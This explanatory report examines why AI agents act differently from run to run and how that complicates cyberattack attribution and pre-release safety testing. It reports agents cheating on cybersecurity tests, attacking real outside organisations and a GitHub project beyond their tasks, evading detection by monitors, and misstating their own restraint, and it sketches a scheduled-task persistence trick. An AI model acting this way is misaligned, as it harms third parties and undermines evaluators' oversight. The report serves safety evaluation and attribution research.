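# Non-deterministic AI agents and the difficulty of attributing cyberattacks and reviewing safety before deployment

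## The basic ideas of agents, attribution and safety review

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a command line or a web browser, that takes many steps towards a goal with little human direction. Companies use agents to write software, analyse data and test the security of computer systems, and attackers use them to break into such systems. These agents are non-deterministic, meaning the same visible input can produce different actions on different occasions. Their actions are also often hard to predict and to explain afterwards. This complicates the work of investigators, who try to trace a cyberattack from actions in a log to the party responsible for them, and of reviewers, who must anticipate actions nobody has seen yet when they decide whether to release an agent.

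In July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, investigated an intrusion in which an autonomous agent had carried out many thousands of actions over a weekend, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company reconstructed the timeline in hours from a log of more than 17,000 events, but it could not identify the model behind the actions or establish a motive. It learned only days later that OpenAI was responsible, according to The Korea Times' *What to know about AI hacking blamed on rogue OpenAI models* (2026).

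### How a language model comes to act

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words stored as whole numbers. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, written p(next token | prompt, tokens generated so far). The software picks one token, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again, until it picks a special end token or the text reaches a length limit.

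Sampling means picking a token at random in proportion to the probabilities. Columbia University's *Lec 10*, a set of course notes on text generation, contrasts it with greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token every time. If three candidates have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, greedy decoding always takes the first, while sampling takes it six times in ten. An operator can also change these odds. A "temperature" of 0.5 squares each probability and rescales the results to about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, while "top-p" sampling with p set to 0.9 drops the least likely candidate and samples from the other two. Greedy decoding should produce the same text every time, but small arithmetic differences on the large distributed systems that serve commercial models can change its output.

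On its own, a model only produces text. The harness is the software that turns that text into action. It gives the model instructions and tools and carries out the model's requests. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) gives the usual definition as agent = model + harness. It also points out that the model's only input is its context, the text it is given, and that the harness controls what is added to the context next.

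*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the process in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In its example, a user asks for an architecture diagram in a project's README file. The harness assembles a prompt from general instructions, a list of available tools, a description of the working folder and the user's request. The model returns a tool call, which is structured text that names a tool and what to do with it, in this case a shell command to print the README. The harness runs the command, appends the file's contents to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model returns a message to the user without another tool call. One request can involve hundreds of tool calls.

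Each new prompt in this loop normally begins with the previous one. A token that sampling happened to pick at step three is therefore part of the input at step four and later steps, along with the resulting command's effects on the machine. When the prompt nears the model's maximum length, the Codex harness replaces it with a shorter version.

According to *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026), the harness determines which tools the model may call, where the agent keeps its working data, how it recovers from failures and when it has to stop. For a reviewer's purposes, the same model in a different harness is a different agent. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats a test of an agent as a test of the model and harness together.

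A run is one execution of an agent on one task, from first instruction to end (Anthropic calls it a "trial"). The stored record of a run is its transcript, also called a "trace" or "trajectory". It includes the agent's messages, its tool calls and their results, and its written reasoning if somebody has kept it. Like any evidence, a transcript can mislead. In Anthropic's example, a transcript ends with the agent stating that it has booked a flight, and checking whether it did means looking for the reservation in the database.

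### What each task has to explain

Attribution means establishing which machine, which operator and which legally responsible party were behind an attack. The operator is whoever set the agent running, and may or may not be the developer that trained the model. Attribution requires an ex-post explanation, which is an account of what caused a particular event, given afterwards. Much of this has little to do with the agent's reasons. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) defines agent attribution as determining, from an observed interaction, the operator who deployed the agent. The paper describes an obstacle to this, which is that the victim sees the harmful traffic, the company hosting the model sees the account that paid for the model calls, and neither sees both. Combining the two sets of records would identify the operator without explaining why the model acted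 as it did. The agent's reasons matter when investigators try to recognise an attacker by habits and style, and when a court asks who intended the harm or could have foreseen it. *Autonomous Hacking* (2026), by the law firm Alston & Bird, identifies the most challenging case as one in which neither developer nor operator anticipated what the agent did.

In a pre-deployment review, a developer, operator or authority uses tests and judgement to decide whether a system may go into use. The review calls for an ex-ante explanation, which is an account, given before the agent runs, of what it will do and why. This explanation covers a whole class of future runs, and for some purposes a statistical answer is enough. A reviewer who knew that an agent would leave its permitted network in one run in ten million might well approve it without being able to say which run that would be. Such a rate is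 hard to establish, because test runs support an estimate only if they resemble future runs, and the resemblance is much easier to judge if the reviewer knows why the agent behaved well in the tests. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) reports that existing benchmarks are narrow compared with what the agents can do, and that researchers understand too little of the models' internal workings to predict behaviour reliably.

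### Deterministic, predictable, explainable, reproducible

People who write about agents often confuse four properties. A system is deterministic if the same complete starting state always leads to the same result. It is predictable if someone can say in advance what it will do, accurately enough to be useful. It is explainable if someone can correctly say what caused its behaviour, and reproducible if a second run from the same starting point gives the same result. Determinism is a property of the system alone, whereas predictability and explainability depend on what people know about it, and reproducibility also depends on what they have recorded and can restore.

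The definition of non-determinism includes the word "visible" because an agent can be fully deterministic and still count as non-deterministic for an investigator who has only the prompt. Computers usually produce random numbers by applying a fixed formula to a starting value, called the seed. Someone who has the seed can repeat the sequence exactly, but it looks random to everyone else.

Backgammon is random, but there is nothing mysterious about it. Nobody can predict the next throw of the dice, though people understand why each face has a one-in-six chance, and a club that ran thousands of games could forecast the share of double sixes quite well. If somebody writes down the throws and moves, a stranger can later follow the game and see how one side lost.

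A hash function, a program that turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, is the opposite case. It is deterministic, reproducible and explained line by line, since its specification is public, each step is simple arithmetic, and a given file produces the same string on every computer. Yet with a well-designed hash function, nobody knows how to predict the string for a new file without running the program, and changing one comma in the file changes the string beyond recognition.

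Agents can behave in regular ways that no one can explain. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) studies agents that analyse data and choose which finding to report. It represents an agent with a fixed prompt as a random mapping, *Q* = *A*(*D*, Ξ), where *D* is the data, Ξ is all the randomness in the model's responses and its tools, and *Q* is the resulting analysis. On simulated data with no real effects, two recent agents that had to produce "one compelling, defensible finding" reported a statistically significant one 54% and 88% of the time, compared with about 5% for a sound test fixed in advance.

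To correct for this, Gunsilius and colleagues rerun the agent on many subsamples of the data and count how often it chooses the same analysis when the results look favourable and when they do not. This measures the agent's tendency well enough to support a statistical correction, without a theory of how the agent searches. In one application, the agent explicitly tried to restrain its search but still chose its analysis 2.42 times as often when the result was significant, so its professed restraint was misleading.

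An agent's run can be hard to repeat exactly. Gruber and Hilgert (2026), in *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, examined the traces that OpenClaw, a widely used open-source personal assistant, leaves on a disk. They fixed every variable they could and still could not make it behave identically from run to run. When asked for a reminder, the agent sometimes created a scheduled job and sometimes edited a text file of standing instructions, so an examiner who knew of only one of these traces might miss the other. Configuration files, stored credentials and the folder layout were the same each time.

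*The Three-Ring Architecture* (2026) bases an argument about governance on a related contrast. In a "butterfly problem", a rule-following program sets off disproportionate consequences, but an investigator can in principle trace them because the program's behaviour is a function of its inputs and logic. Language-model agents pose a "dice problem", and the paper holds that they lack this traceability. That claim is too strong. The written record of a backgammon game preserves the chain of events even though chance affected every turn, and a complete transcript does much the same for an agent by showing which command followed which result. The transcript does not show why the model gave that command a high probability, and in this respect agents differ from dice, which people understand.

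### The thesis in a strong and a weak version

This report examines the claim that attribution and safety review are harder when an agent's actions are difficult to explain both before and after they occur. Earlier work has mostly treated the parts of this claim separately. On attribution, Gruber and Hilgert cite earlier work by Schneider and Breitinger, who asked how an investigator could tell whether an AI system had only executed predefined logic or had shown behaviour of its own. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) lists what investigators need, including activity logs, documentation of and access to the system, and information about its tools. Developers and operators may hold much of this, but outsiders often do not. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) adds that an agent's behaviour becomes apparent over a whole sequence of steps, and proposes incident reports detailed enough to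 help others reproduce what happened.

*AgentLoupe* (2026) covers both problems. It describes non-deterministic sequences of actions as difficult to vet in advance, then shows how their effects can become hard to trace to their origin. In its example, an attacker asks an agent to install an hourly scheduled task, and the agent writes a script that will open a connection back to the attacker. The agent then exits. An hour later, the operating system's own scheduler runs the script, and the connection appears in the logs as an isolated event with nothing to link it to the conversation that caused it. Ex-post explanation fails here, but a fully deterministic agent would leave the same gap. Anyone who attributes such a failure to non-determinism therefore has to check whether it would also occur with a deterministic agent.

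The strong version of the thesis is that both tasks become impossible. *SoK* (2025), a survey of trust and permissions in agents, makes this claim about review. It equates predicting whether an agent will take some sensitive action with the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will ever stop. No general procedure can answer that question for all programs and inputs. *SoK* concludes from this that nobody can quantify the risk beforehand.

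The halting problem does not rule out assessing an agent's risks before deployment. It concerns all possible programs with no limit on running time, whereas a reviewer has one agent and can cap its runs at, say, two hundred steps. Repeated runs can begin to show whether the agent deletes a database within that limit. Engineers already assess the risks of ordinary software, which falls under the same theorem. The theorem does not depend on sampling either, since it holds for deterministic programs. Motor insurers similarly price drivers' risk without being able to predict individual accidents. *SoK* is more persuasive in its narrower observation that permission to read email lets an agent either summarise meeting notes or collect password-reset links, so a reviewer who approves the permission does not yet know which the agent will do.

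The weak version of the claim is that attribution and review take more work and give less certain results. Chocron and colleagues hold something close to this view for attribution. They think existing methods are good enough for any single incident, but each one needs its own investigation across several organisations, and agents can produce incidents faster than people can investigate them. Csernatoni and Pawlak (2026), in *When AI Agents Attack*, likewise think that existing attribution frameworks can still function, but with more complexity and more false signals from machines. They illustrate the scale with Moltbook, a social network for agents, where about 17,000 people were behind more than 1.5 million agent accounts.

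Another objection to the thesis is that the explanation lies in human decisions rather than in the agent. Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, told reporters after the Hugging Face intrusion that people decide to switch off safeguards, and that talk of an agent acting on its own shifts some of the blame away from the company. This is a fair point about blame, and it may be most of what a court needs for the last step of attribution. It helps a reviewer less, because a reviewer who knows exactly which safeguards are off still has to estimate what the agent will do without them.

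The strong version of the claim, that attacks by AI agents cannot be attributed, is disproved by a single successful attribution, and the Hugging Face case ended in one. The weak version, that agents make attribution harder, requires a comparison with human attackers. Chocron and colleagues concede that human attackers create the same gap between what victims see and what other companies' logs contain, so researchers need to measure how much agents add to the existing difficulty.

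## Why the same agent acts differently from run to run

How much non-determinism adds to the work of investigators and reviewers depends partly on whether anyone can remove it. An agent's behavior varies between runs partly because the software picks tokens at random by design and rounding errors change with server load. The model, the hardware, or the web pages, files and other agents that the agent interacts with may also have changed since the last run. An operator could easily switch off some of this variation, but some would remain even on a deterministic computer.

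### Sampling and temperature

For each token in its vocabulary, a model computes a score, or "logit", and the software turns the scores into probabilities. If zᵢ is the score of token i and T is the temperature, the probability of token i is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where the sum runs over every token in the vocabulary, so that the probabilities add up to one. At T = 1 the formula gives the model's unadjusted probabilities. A smaller T widens the gaps between the scores and favours the leading token, and a larger T narrows them. Three candidates with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at T = 1 move to about 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19 at T = 2, while at T = 0.1 the leader gets about 0.999. The formula has no value at T = 0, so serving software treats a temperature of zero as an instruction to decode greedily.

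If a model gives three possible next tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, two runs will pick different tokens 54% of the time, so at ordinary temperatures runs diverge almost at once. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured this for coding agents in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*. They ran three models in two harnesses at two temperatures on the 500 tasks of SWE-Bench Verified, a collection of real bug reports and feature requests from open-source projects. They repeated each combination ten times, for a total of 60,000 runs. With the coding model DeepSWE-preview at a temperature of 1.0, two runs of the same task typically first differed at the fifth token.

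Operators accept this variation partly because sampling can help a model solve more tasks. The same model solved 31.4% of the tasks at a temperature of 1.0 and 20.4% at zero, though a larger one, Devstral 2, solved about 64% at both settings. Most providers use 1.0 as the default, according to *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026).

An operator can also keep the sampling and fix the seed, so that the random numbers repeat. SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* explains that SGLang, an open-source program for serving models, accepts a seed with each request. Answers then vary from seed to seed but repeat when a seed is reused. This works only if the model computes the same probabilities each time, and those can shift between runs.

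### Why the order of a sum matters

Bjarnason and colleagues found that their agents' scores varied from run to run at least as much at a temperature of zero as at the usual settings.

The cause lies in how computers add. They store most fractional numbers in floating-point form, which works like scientific notation with a fixed number of significant digits. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1000, 4 and 4. If it adds them from left to right, it gets 1004, which it rounds to 1000, then adds the other 4 and rounds to 1000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, then 1008, which it rounds to 1010. The correct total is 1008, so both results are wrong, and they differ only because of the order of addition.

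Real formats keep more digits, but sometimes not many more. Models commonly run in BF16, a 16-bit format that stores seven binary digits after the leading one, equivalent to between two and three decimal digits. In BF16, the number 1.00012 becomes 1.0. The 32-bit format FP32 stores 23 binary digits after the leading one and is far more accurate. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0, which produces two different totals in BF16, depending on the order, but only one in FP32. More precision makes such discrepancies smaller and rarer but doesn't eliminate them. In Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a short program adds eight numbers whose exact total is zero, shuffling them 10,000 times, and gets 102 different totals.

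Computing one token takes an enormous number of sums, many of them thousands of terms long. Most models run on graphics processors, or GPUs, which divide this work among many small cores. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, argues that a common explanation for non-determinism is mostly wrong. In that explanation, which Yuan and colleagues give, the cores finish in an unpredictable order and the chip adds up their results as they arrive. When the lab's researchers multiplied the same two matrices on a GPU a thousand times, the results were identical to the last bit. Software for running language models has largely stopped adding results in order of arrival, because other methods are about as fast.

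Later measurements mostly support the company and suggest that truly random arithmetic exists but is rare and avoidable. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, ran several models on rented GPUs, keeping the type of GPU, the software, the number format and the division of the model among GPUs the same. Repeated runs matched bit for bit, even on different physical cards, except when they used certain routines for compressed models, which add results in whatever order they arrive. *Recency Is the Wrong Axis* (2026) reports another exception on Nvidia's GH200 chips, where an identical rerun matched exactly at only 30% of positions. The researchers traced the problem to one library's routine for attention, the part of the model that relates each token to earlier ones. With that routine switched off, every position matched and the model ran no slower.

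### How other people's requests change the answer

The arithmetic usually repeats exactly, so Thinking Machines Lab attributes the variation to the number of requests the server is handling. Servers gather requests into batches and run each batch through the model together. With a large batch, the software can give each core a whole sum to compute. With a small batch, that would leave many cores idle, so the software splits each sum across several cores and then adds the partial totals. A sum of 100 terms might become five sums of 20, which changes the order of addition and therefore the rounding.

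Server load determines batch size, which determines the order of the sums. Only the number of neighbouring requests seems to matter, as Cankaya never saw their content make a difference. The server as a whole is deterministic, since the same requests in the same batches would produce the same outputs, but each user sees only one of those requests.

According to *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026), the order can also depend on how much of a prompt the server has already processed and stored. This matters for agents because servers save time by reusing their work on the part of each prompt that repeats the previous one.

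Most of these rounding differences don't change the text, because the most probable token is usually well ahead of the second most probable. They matter when the two are nearly tied. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, greedy decoding picked "know" in one run, where it had a probability of 49.75% and "have" had 43.91%, but picked "have" in another, where "have" had 46.65% and "know" had 46.64%.

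Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, measured how often the two most probable tokens are nearly tied, using 2.6 million generated tokens. At about 1% of positions, the leading token was at most about 10% more probable than the runner-up. Switching GPU types in BF16 typically changed the ratio of the two probabilities by about 6%, enough to reverse the order in some of these near ties. The number of near ties falls roughly in proportion to the gap used to define them, so ten times more precision produces about a tenth as many reversals. No level of precision eliminates reversals unless the results agree exactly.

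To see the effect on text, Thinking Machines Lab sent Qwen3-235B, a large model whose weights anyone can download, the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the physicist's date of birth. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City", and the answers diverged further after that. When the researchers switched to routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical, which is strong evidence that changes in the order of addition had caused the variation.

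Yuan and colleagues ran four models with greedy decoding on five sets of maths and programming problems, in 12 configurations that combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32 requests. They repeated the tests in BF16, FP32 and an intermediate format. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small model that writes out long reasoning before it answers, varied the most. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME maths contest, its accuracy in BF16 had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the configurations. The standard deviation of its output length on a given problem averaged about 9,000 tokens. Both figures were zero in FP32. On the MATH500 set of maths problems, more than 90% of its outputs diverged at some point in BF16, compared with 2.2% in FP32.

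The accuracy figure is less alarming than it looks, since one problem out of 30 is worth 3.3 points. The two models that do not write long reasoning had standard deviations below two points on the same contest. The configurations differed in hardware, so the experiment shows how much changing the hardware can alter a result, not how much results vary on one server over a day.

Xin and colleagues provide better evidence on the effect of load alone. They gave two models 1,319 school maths problems at three levels of load on the same machines, again with greedy decoding. The text changed on 790 problems with one model and 484 with the other, but the final answer changed on only 33 and 16. In this test, most changes in wording therefore didn't affect the answer. However, an agent with a vague goal and a command line has more ways to reach a different outcome than a model solving a school maths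 problem, where many lines of working lead to the same right answer.

### How small differences compound

Suppose two runs that have matched so far have a 0.1% chance of picking different tokens at the next position. The chance that they are still identical after L tokens is 0.999ᴸ. That is 37% for 1,000 tokens and about 0.005%, or one pair of runs in 22,000, for 10,000 tokens. An agent that works for hours can easily produce more than 10,000 tokens.

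The formula assumes that divergence is equally likely at every position, which isn't true of real text. All 1,000 Feynman answers were identical for the first 102 tokens and then split at one particular phrase. Even so, the formula works fairly well. Cooper and colleagues estimated p from their measurements of near ties and used the formula to predict how many problems would diverge. Across 18 combinations of model, test and method, the median prediction was 1.5 times the measured figure.

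The chance of divergence per token can be higher than 0.1%. In the Feynman experiment, no single version accounted for more than 7.8% of the answers, so two answers picked at random would match at most 7.8% of the time. Over 1,000 tokens, that implies an average chance of divergence of at least 0.25% per token.

A single differing token can change the outcome of a whole task, because later prompts contain it. Bjarnason and colleagues describe two runs in which an agent at temperature zero had to add a feature to Django, a framework for building websites. The first 93 tokens of reasoning were the same, but then one run continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". In the first run, the agent searched a single file and put its change in the wrong place, which broke the program. In the second, it searched a whole directory, found the right place and completed the task.

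It is hard to tell from one pair of runs whether the choice of verb itself led to the wider search. But the runs split before either agent had called a tool, so a change in a file or a slow command cannot explain the split. In the same experiments, DeepSWE-preview's runs typically first differed at the fifth token, or at the 56th when the temperature was set to zero. Even the 56th token is very early in a run that may contain dozens of tool calls.

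### New versions, other hardware and a changing world

The differences described so far occur even when the model stays the same. When a developer releases a new version, the scores change by much more than a rounding error, and tests of the old version are then evidence about a different system. An investigator who queries a model a month after an attack has the same problem if the service now runs a different model under the same name.

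Changes to the serving software are less obvious. Cankaya found that major updates to the libraries that do the calculations shifted a model's internal values by 1–5%, while minor firmware differences had no effect. Different types of GPU also produce different values, because their circuits group additions differently and the software selects different routines for each. Cooper and colleagues ran three models on four sets of problems using three types of Nvidia GPU. In BF16 with greedy decoding, the models produced different text on at least two of the GPU types for between 31% and 100% of the problems in each set. Yuan and colleagues point out that users often cannot control which hardware they get, because it depends on availability.

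An agent may also act differently because its environment has changed between runs. A news page may have changed since yesterday, a command may time out because the machine is busy, or another agent may have edited a file a moment earlier. These differences enter the next prompt, and the model produces different output because its input is different. If the other agent also runs on a language model, its random variation affects this agent's environment too.

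Nobody seems to have measured well how much of an agent's variation comes from these sources. Bjarnason and colleagues mention tool execution and timing as possible causes but do not separate them from the effects of the model. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* removes them by using ten simulated tools, for email, calendars and similar tasks, that always return the same result for the same request. Any remaining variation has to come from the model. This is a sensible way to study a model, but it doesn't measure how much more the agent would vary on the open web.

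Details of the environment can also enter a prompt unnoticed. Cooper and colleagues discovered that the standard prompt template for the Llama 3.2 models inserts the current date. When a series of tests ran past midnight, up to 37.6% of outputs differed between GPUs in cases that otherwise showed no difference. The hardware appeared to be the cause until the researchers held the date constant.

### Batch-invariant computation

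Engineers already know how to remove the effect of server load by making the computation batch-invariant. *CoRun* (2026) defines a computation as batch-invariant if a request receives the same output regardless of the other requests in its batch and its position among them. This requires the software to add up each request's numbers in an order that does not depend on the batch.

Attention is the hardest part to make batch-invariant. Suppose the model has to sum over 1,000 earlier tokens. Ordinary software splits the sum into however many pieces would keep the GPU busy, perhaps four pieces of 250. On a busier server it might use two pieces of 500. Thinking Machines Lab's batch-invariant method fixes the size of the pieces instead, so it always splits this sum into three pieces of 256 and one of 232, even when a different split would keep the GPU busier.

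Batch-invariant software is slower. In the company's own test, a small model took 26 seconds to process 1,000 short requests with the ordinary software, 55 seconds with an initial batch-invariant version and 42 seconds with a batch-invariant version that had a better attention routine. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported an average slowdown of 34% for SGLang's version.

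Other tests found larger slowdowns. *LLM-42* (2026) found that adding a single request that needed determinism cut a whole batch's throughput by 56%, because every request in the batch had to use the slower routines. Xin and colleagues measured the time per output token under a range of loads. SGLang's deterministic mode took 1.6 to 6.3 times as long as its normal mode, and the deterministic mode of vLLM, another open-source serving program, took 2.8 to 10.3 times as long. Some of the largest slowdowns came from overloaded servers whose queues kept growing, but the slowdown was also substantial on servers that weren't overloaded.

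These costs probably reflect the current software more than any fundamental limit. Xin and colleagues noticed that many fast routines are batch-invariant on their own, and that results vary when the server switches between routines as the batch changes. Their system, Detent, fixes the few values that control the switching, and took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long as normal. It has to be tuned for the expected kind of traffic, though. One model took up to 4.17 times as long with settings meant for another kind of traffic as it did with the right ones. *BlockLock* (2026) keeps the shape of the batch constant, with a reported overhead of 5.4–6.9%. The Chinese developer DeepSeek built batch-invariant routines for its own models, with "minimal performance overhead" according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

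The two main open-source serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, now offer batch invariance but leave it off by default. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* describes its version as a beta. It works on recent Nvidia GPUs and some from AMD and Intel, and the developers have tested it with several dozen downloadable models. An operator who serves a downloadable model can turn the feature on, but a customer who rents a model from its developer depends on what the developer offers. In January 2026, *LLM-42* observed that people used deterministic inference mainly for debugging and verification and seldom for serving real users.

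Outputs can still vary between runs with batch invariance. vLLM's *Reproducibility* guarantees repeatable results only on the same hardware and with the same version of vLLM. Detent's outputs match only while the model, the hardware and Detent's settings stay the same. Random sampling can also make outputs vary. Xin and colleagues found that sampled outputs in SGLang's deterministic mode changed in all 20 tests where another request in the batch used greedy decoding or top-p, although SGLang's documentation guarantees the same response for the same seed.

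Engineers can also remove some of the dependence on hardware. Cooper and colleagues wrote routines that add numbers in the same order on every type of GPU, but these routines do not use the chips' fastest circuits. With them, the share of problems whose text differed between the three GPU types tested fell to zero in 11 of 12 combinations of model and test. In the twelfth, one problem (0.08%) still differed, which they traced to an attention routine they had not replaced.

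Cankaya proposes allowing the variation and recording its causes. Most of the relevant conditions, such as the GPU type and software version, stay fixed while a server runs. Batch size changes, but recording it takes only one whole number for each pass through the model. Keeping this record doesn't slow down the original run, and an investigator who has it, the seed and matching equipment could exactly repeat the computation a model performed during an attack.

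### What an operator could fix, and what would stay unpredictable

Xin and colleagues write a model's output as a function

y = F(x, s; M, D, T; B)

where x is the prompt, s the seed, M the model, D the hardware and serving software, T a set of fixed tuning values and B the state of the batch. Whoever runs the server can control everything except x. They can fix the seed, keep the old model and machines, and use batch-invariant routines so that B drops out. They would lose some speed, and they would have to forgo upgrades or keep old versions running alongside new ones. For this reason, non-determinism inside the server is an engineering choice, even if it is often a reasonable one.

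After an agent's first step, the prompt x includes whatever its tools have returned. A tester can hold these results constant with simulated tools or saved copies of web pages. An operator cannot do so in normal use, because an agent such as a research assistant needs current information to do its job.

If an operator did all of this and the web also stayed the same, the agent would be deterministic but, like the hash function, still unpredictable on new inputs. Even a new date in the Llama template changes the input. Bjarnason and colleagues cite earlier studies in which changes to spacing, punctuation or capital letters that kept the meaning the same substantially changed how well models performed. A deterministic server would have given the same account of Feynman's life 1,000 times, but nobody could tell from those answers how the account would begin if the request had said "Please tell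 me".

Determinism could give a reviewer false confidence. For example, a deterministic agent might delete the wrong folder in response to one in fifty phrasings of a task. If the reviewer tests only one of the other forty-nine, the agent will pass every time, and runs after the first will add no information. The reviewer would have to vary the wording to find the fault. With sampling switched on, repeated runs explore some alternative paths even when the wording stays the same.

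## What testing before release can and cannot show

A reviewer of ordinary software can often check a program's output for a given input just once, because the same input will produce the same output again. A non-deterministic agent may respond differently each time, so passing a test once shows only that it can pass. To estimate how often it passes, the reviewer has to run the test many times.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, measured how often five models from OpenAI and Anthropic cheated on cybersecurity tasks with clear rules, using 475 runs per model. All five sometimes broke the rules, for example by searching online for the solution or attacking systems outside the task, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Claude Mythos Preview cheated in 7.8% of runs and GPT-5.4 in 14.1%,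 with the other three in between. A pass/fail checklist would hide these differences because all five models would fail. But if every run carried the same 7.8% risk, a reviewer who ran Mythos Preview only ten times would have a 44% chance of seeing no cheating and passing it.

The measured rate of cheating depends on how well the cheating is detected. AISI used an automated monitor and treats its figures as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some cases. Asking the models about their behaviour can't replace monitoring, because they described it as wrong less than half the time.

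### How consistently an agent behaves

Two agents with the same failure rate can pose very different problems for a reviewer. Suppose each succeeds in 80% of its attempts at ten tasks, but one always fails the same two tasks while the other fails each task at random one time in five. An operator can avoid the first agent's failures by not giving it those two tasks, but the second agent could fail on any task.

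Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measure this difference in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They run each task several times, record the share of successes p̂, and give the task a score of (2p̂ − 1)². The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The agent's "outcome consistency" is the average score over all tasks. An agent that always fails the same two tasks out of ten and always passes the other eight gets 1, while one that fails each task one time in five gets 0.36.

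Researchers tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on 165 general research tasks and 26 simulated customer-service tasks, running each task five times. Outcome consistency was low for every model. Overall reliability, which also included robustness to faults and rewording and the accuracy of the agents' stated confidence, improved only slightly over 24 months of releases. The agents chose similar kinds of action from run to run but took them in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to solve a task. Many models handled simulated technical faults well but did worse when the researchers reworded an instruction without changing its meaning.

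Five runs per task give only a coarse measure. An agent that succeeded exactly half the time would score 0.2 on average instead of 0, because success rates in small samples often differ from the true rate by chance. The comparison over time also mixes temperature settings. The researchers set the temperature to zero where they could, but reasoning models ran at their default temperature because users cannot change it.

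Consistency is also different from safety. An agent that deletes the customer database on every run is perfectly consistent, although the first test run would reveal the problem. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall score because an average would hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does something catastrophic in the remaining 1%. On the customer-service tasks, the newest models broke the rules less often than older ones, and serious violations were rare. This is good for users, but rare failures are the hardest for a reviewer to measure.

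### The rule of three

Suppose an agent has a fixed probability p of doing something unacceptable in any one run, and the runs are independent, so the outcome of one has no bearing on the next. The chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. A reviewer who has just watched n clean runs can ask how large p could be before such luck became implausible. With a 5% chance as the cut-off,

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

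Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If n independent runs produce no failures, then 3/n is an upper bound on the failure rate at 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It works because any higher rate would produce at least one failure in more than 95% of tests of n runs.

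After 1,000 runs without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 0.3%. If a million people then use the agent once each, the test results are consistent with anywhere from zero to about 3,000 failures. A reviewer would need three million runs without a failure to lower the bound to one in a million, and a single failure in those runs would raise the bound.

The rule also assumes that the reviewer notices every failure. If a monitor detects only half of them, the chance of a visible failure is p/2 and the bound doubles to 6/n. For 1,000 runs with no detected failures, the bound is 6,000 failures per million runs.

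### Six runs in 141,006

Few real figures exist for failures this rare, but Anthropic published some in July 2026 after searching its own test records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a Claude model broke into the real systems of an outside organisation in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, a reviewer would need about 70,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. The chance would be 35% with 10,000 runs and 4% with 1,000.

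Those calculations treat the six runs as independent, which they weren't. Four of them used the same scenario, in which the made-up target company happened to share its name with a real website. In all four, Claude had trouble reaching the simulated target, found the real company online and attacked it. The shared name made further runs of the scenario likely to go the same way, so the four runs are closer to one piece of evidence than to four. Counting three incidents instead of six runs halves the rate to one in 47,000 and doubles the number of runs needed to about 140,000.

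A clean result is even weaker evidence when the runs are not independent. A test of 1,000 runs might consist of ten scenarios repeated a hundred times each. If the scenario alone determines whether the agent misbehaves, the reviewer has only ten observations, and the other 990 runs add no information. Ten clean scenarios are compatible with misbehaviour in up to 26% of scenarios.

The 141,006 runs were also unlike ordinary use. They were tests of hacking ability, with the classifiers and monitoring that normally block misuse switched off. In the affected runs, the agent had internet access, although the prompt stated that it did not. Customers will rarely use an agent under that combination of conditions, and they will use it under others that nobody tested.

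Another set of tests produced a much higher rate. In late July 2026, AISI ran seven models on two simulated corporate networks, this time with internet access deliberately switched on. Agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. That is 8.2%, or about 1,900 times Anthropic's rate. AISI counted a wider range of actions, such as registering accounts on outside services, so the two figures do not measure the same thing. Even so, a reviewer who used either rate to predict the other would have been badly wrong.

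In the worst of AISI's runs, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real project on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. Anthropic later restarted the model from one point in that run's transcript, and it launched the attack in 83% of the repeats. Three other models did so in 0–13%, as Kumari reported in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. So an agent can be harmless in nearly all runs but dangerous in most of the runs that reach a certain situation.

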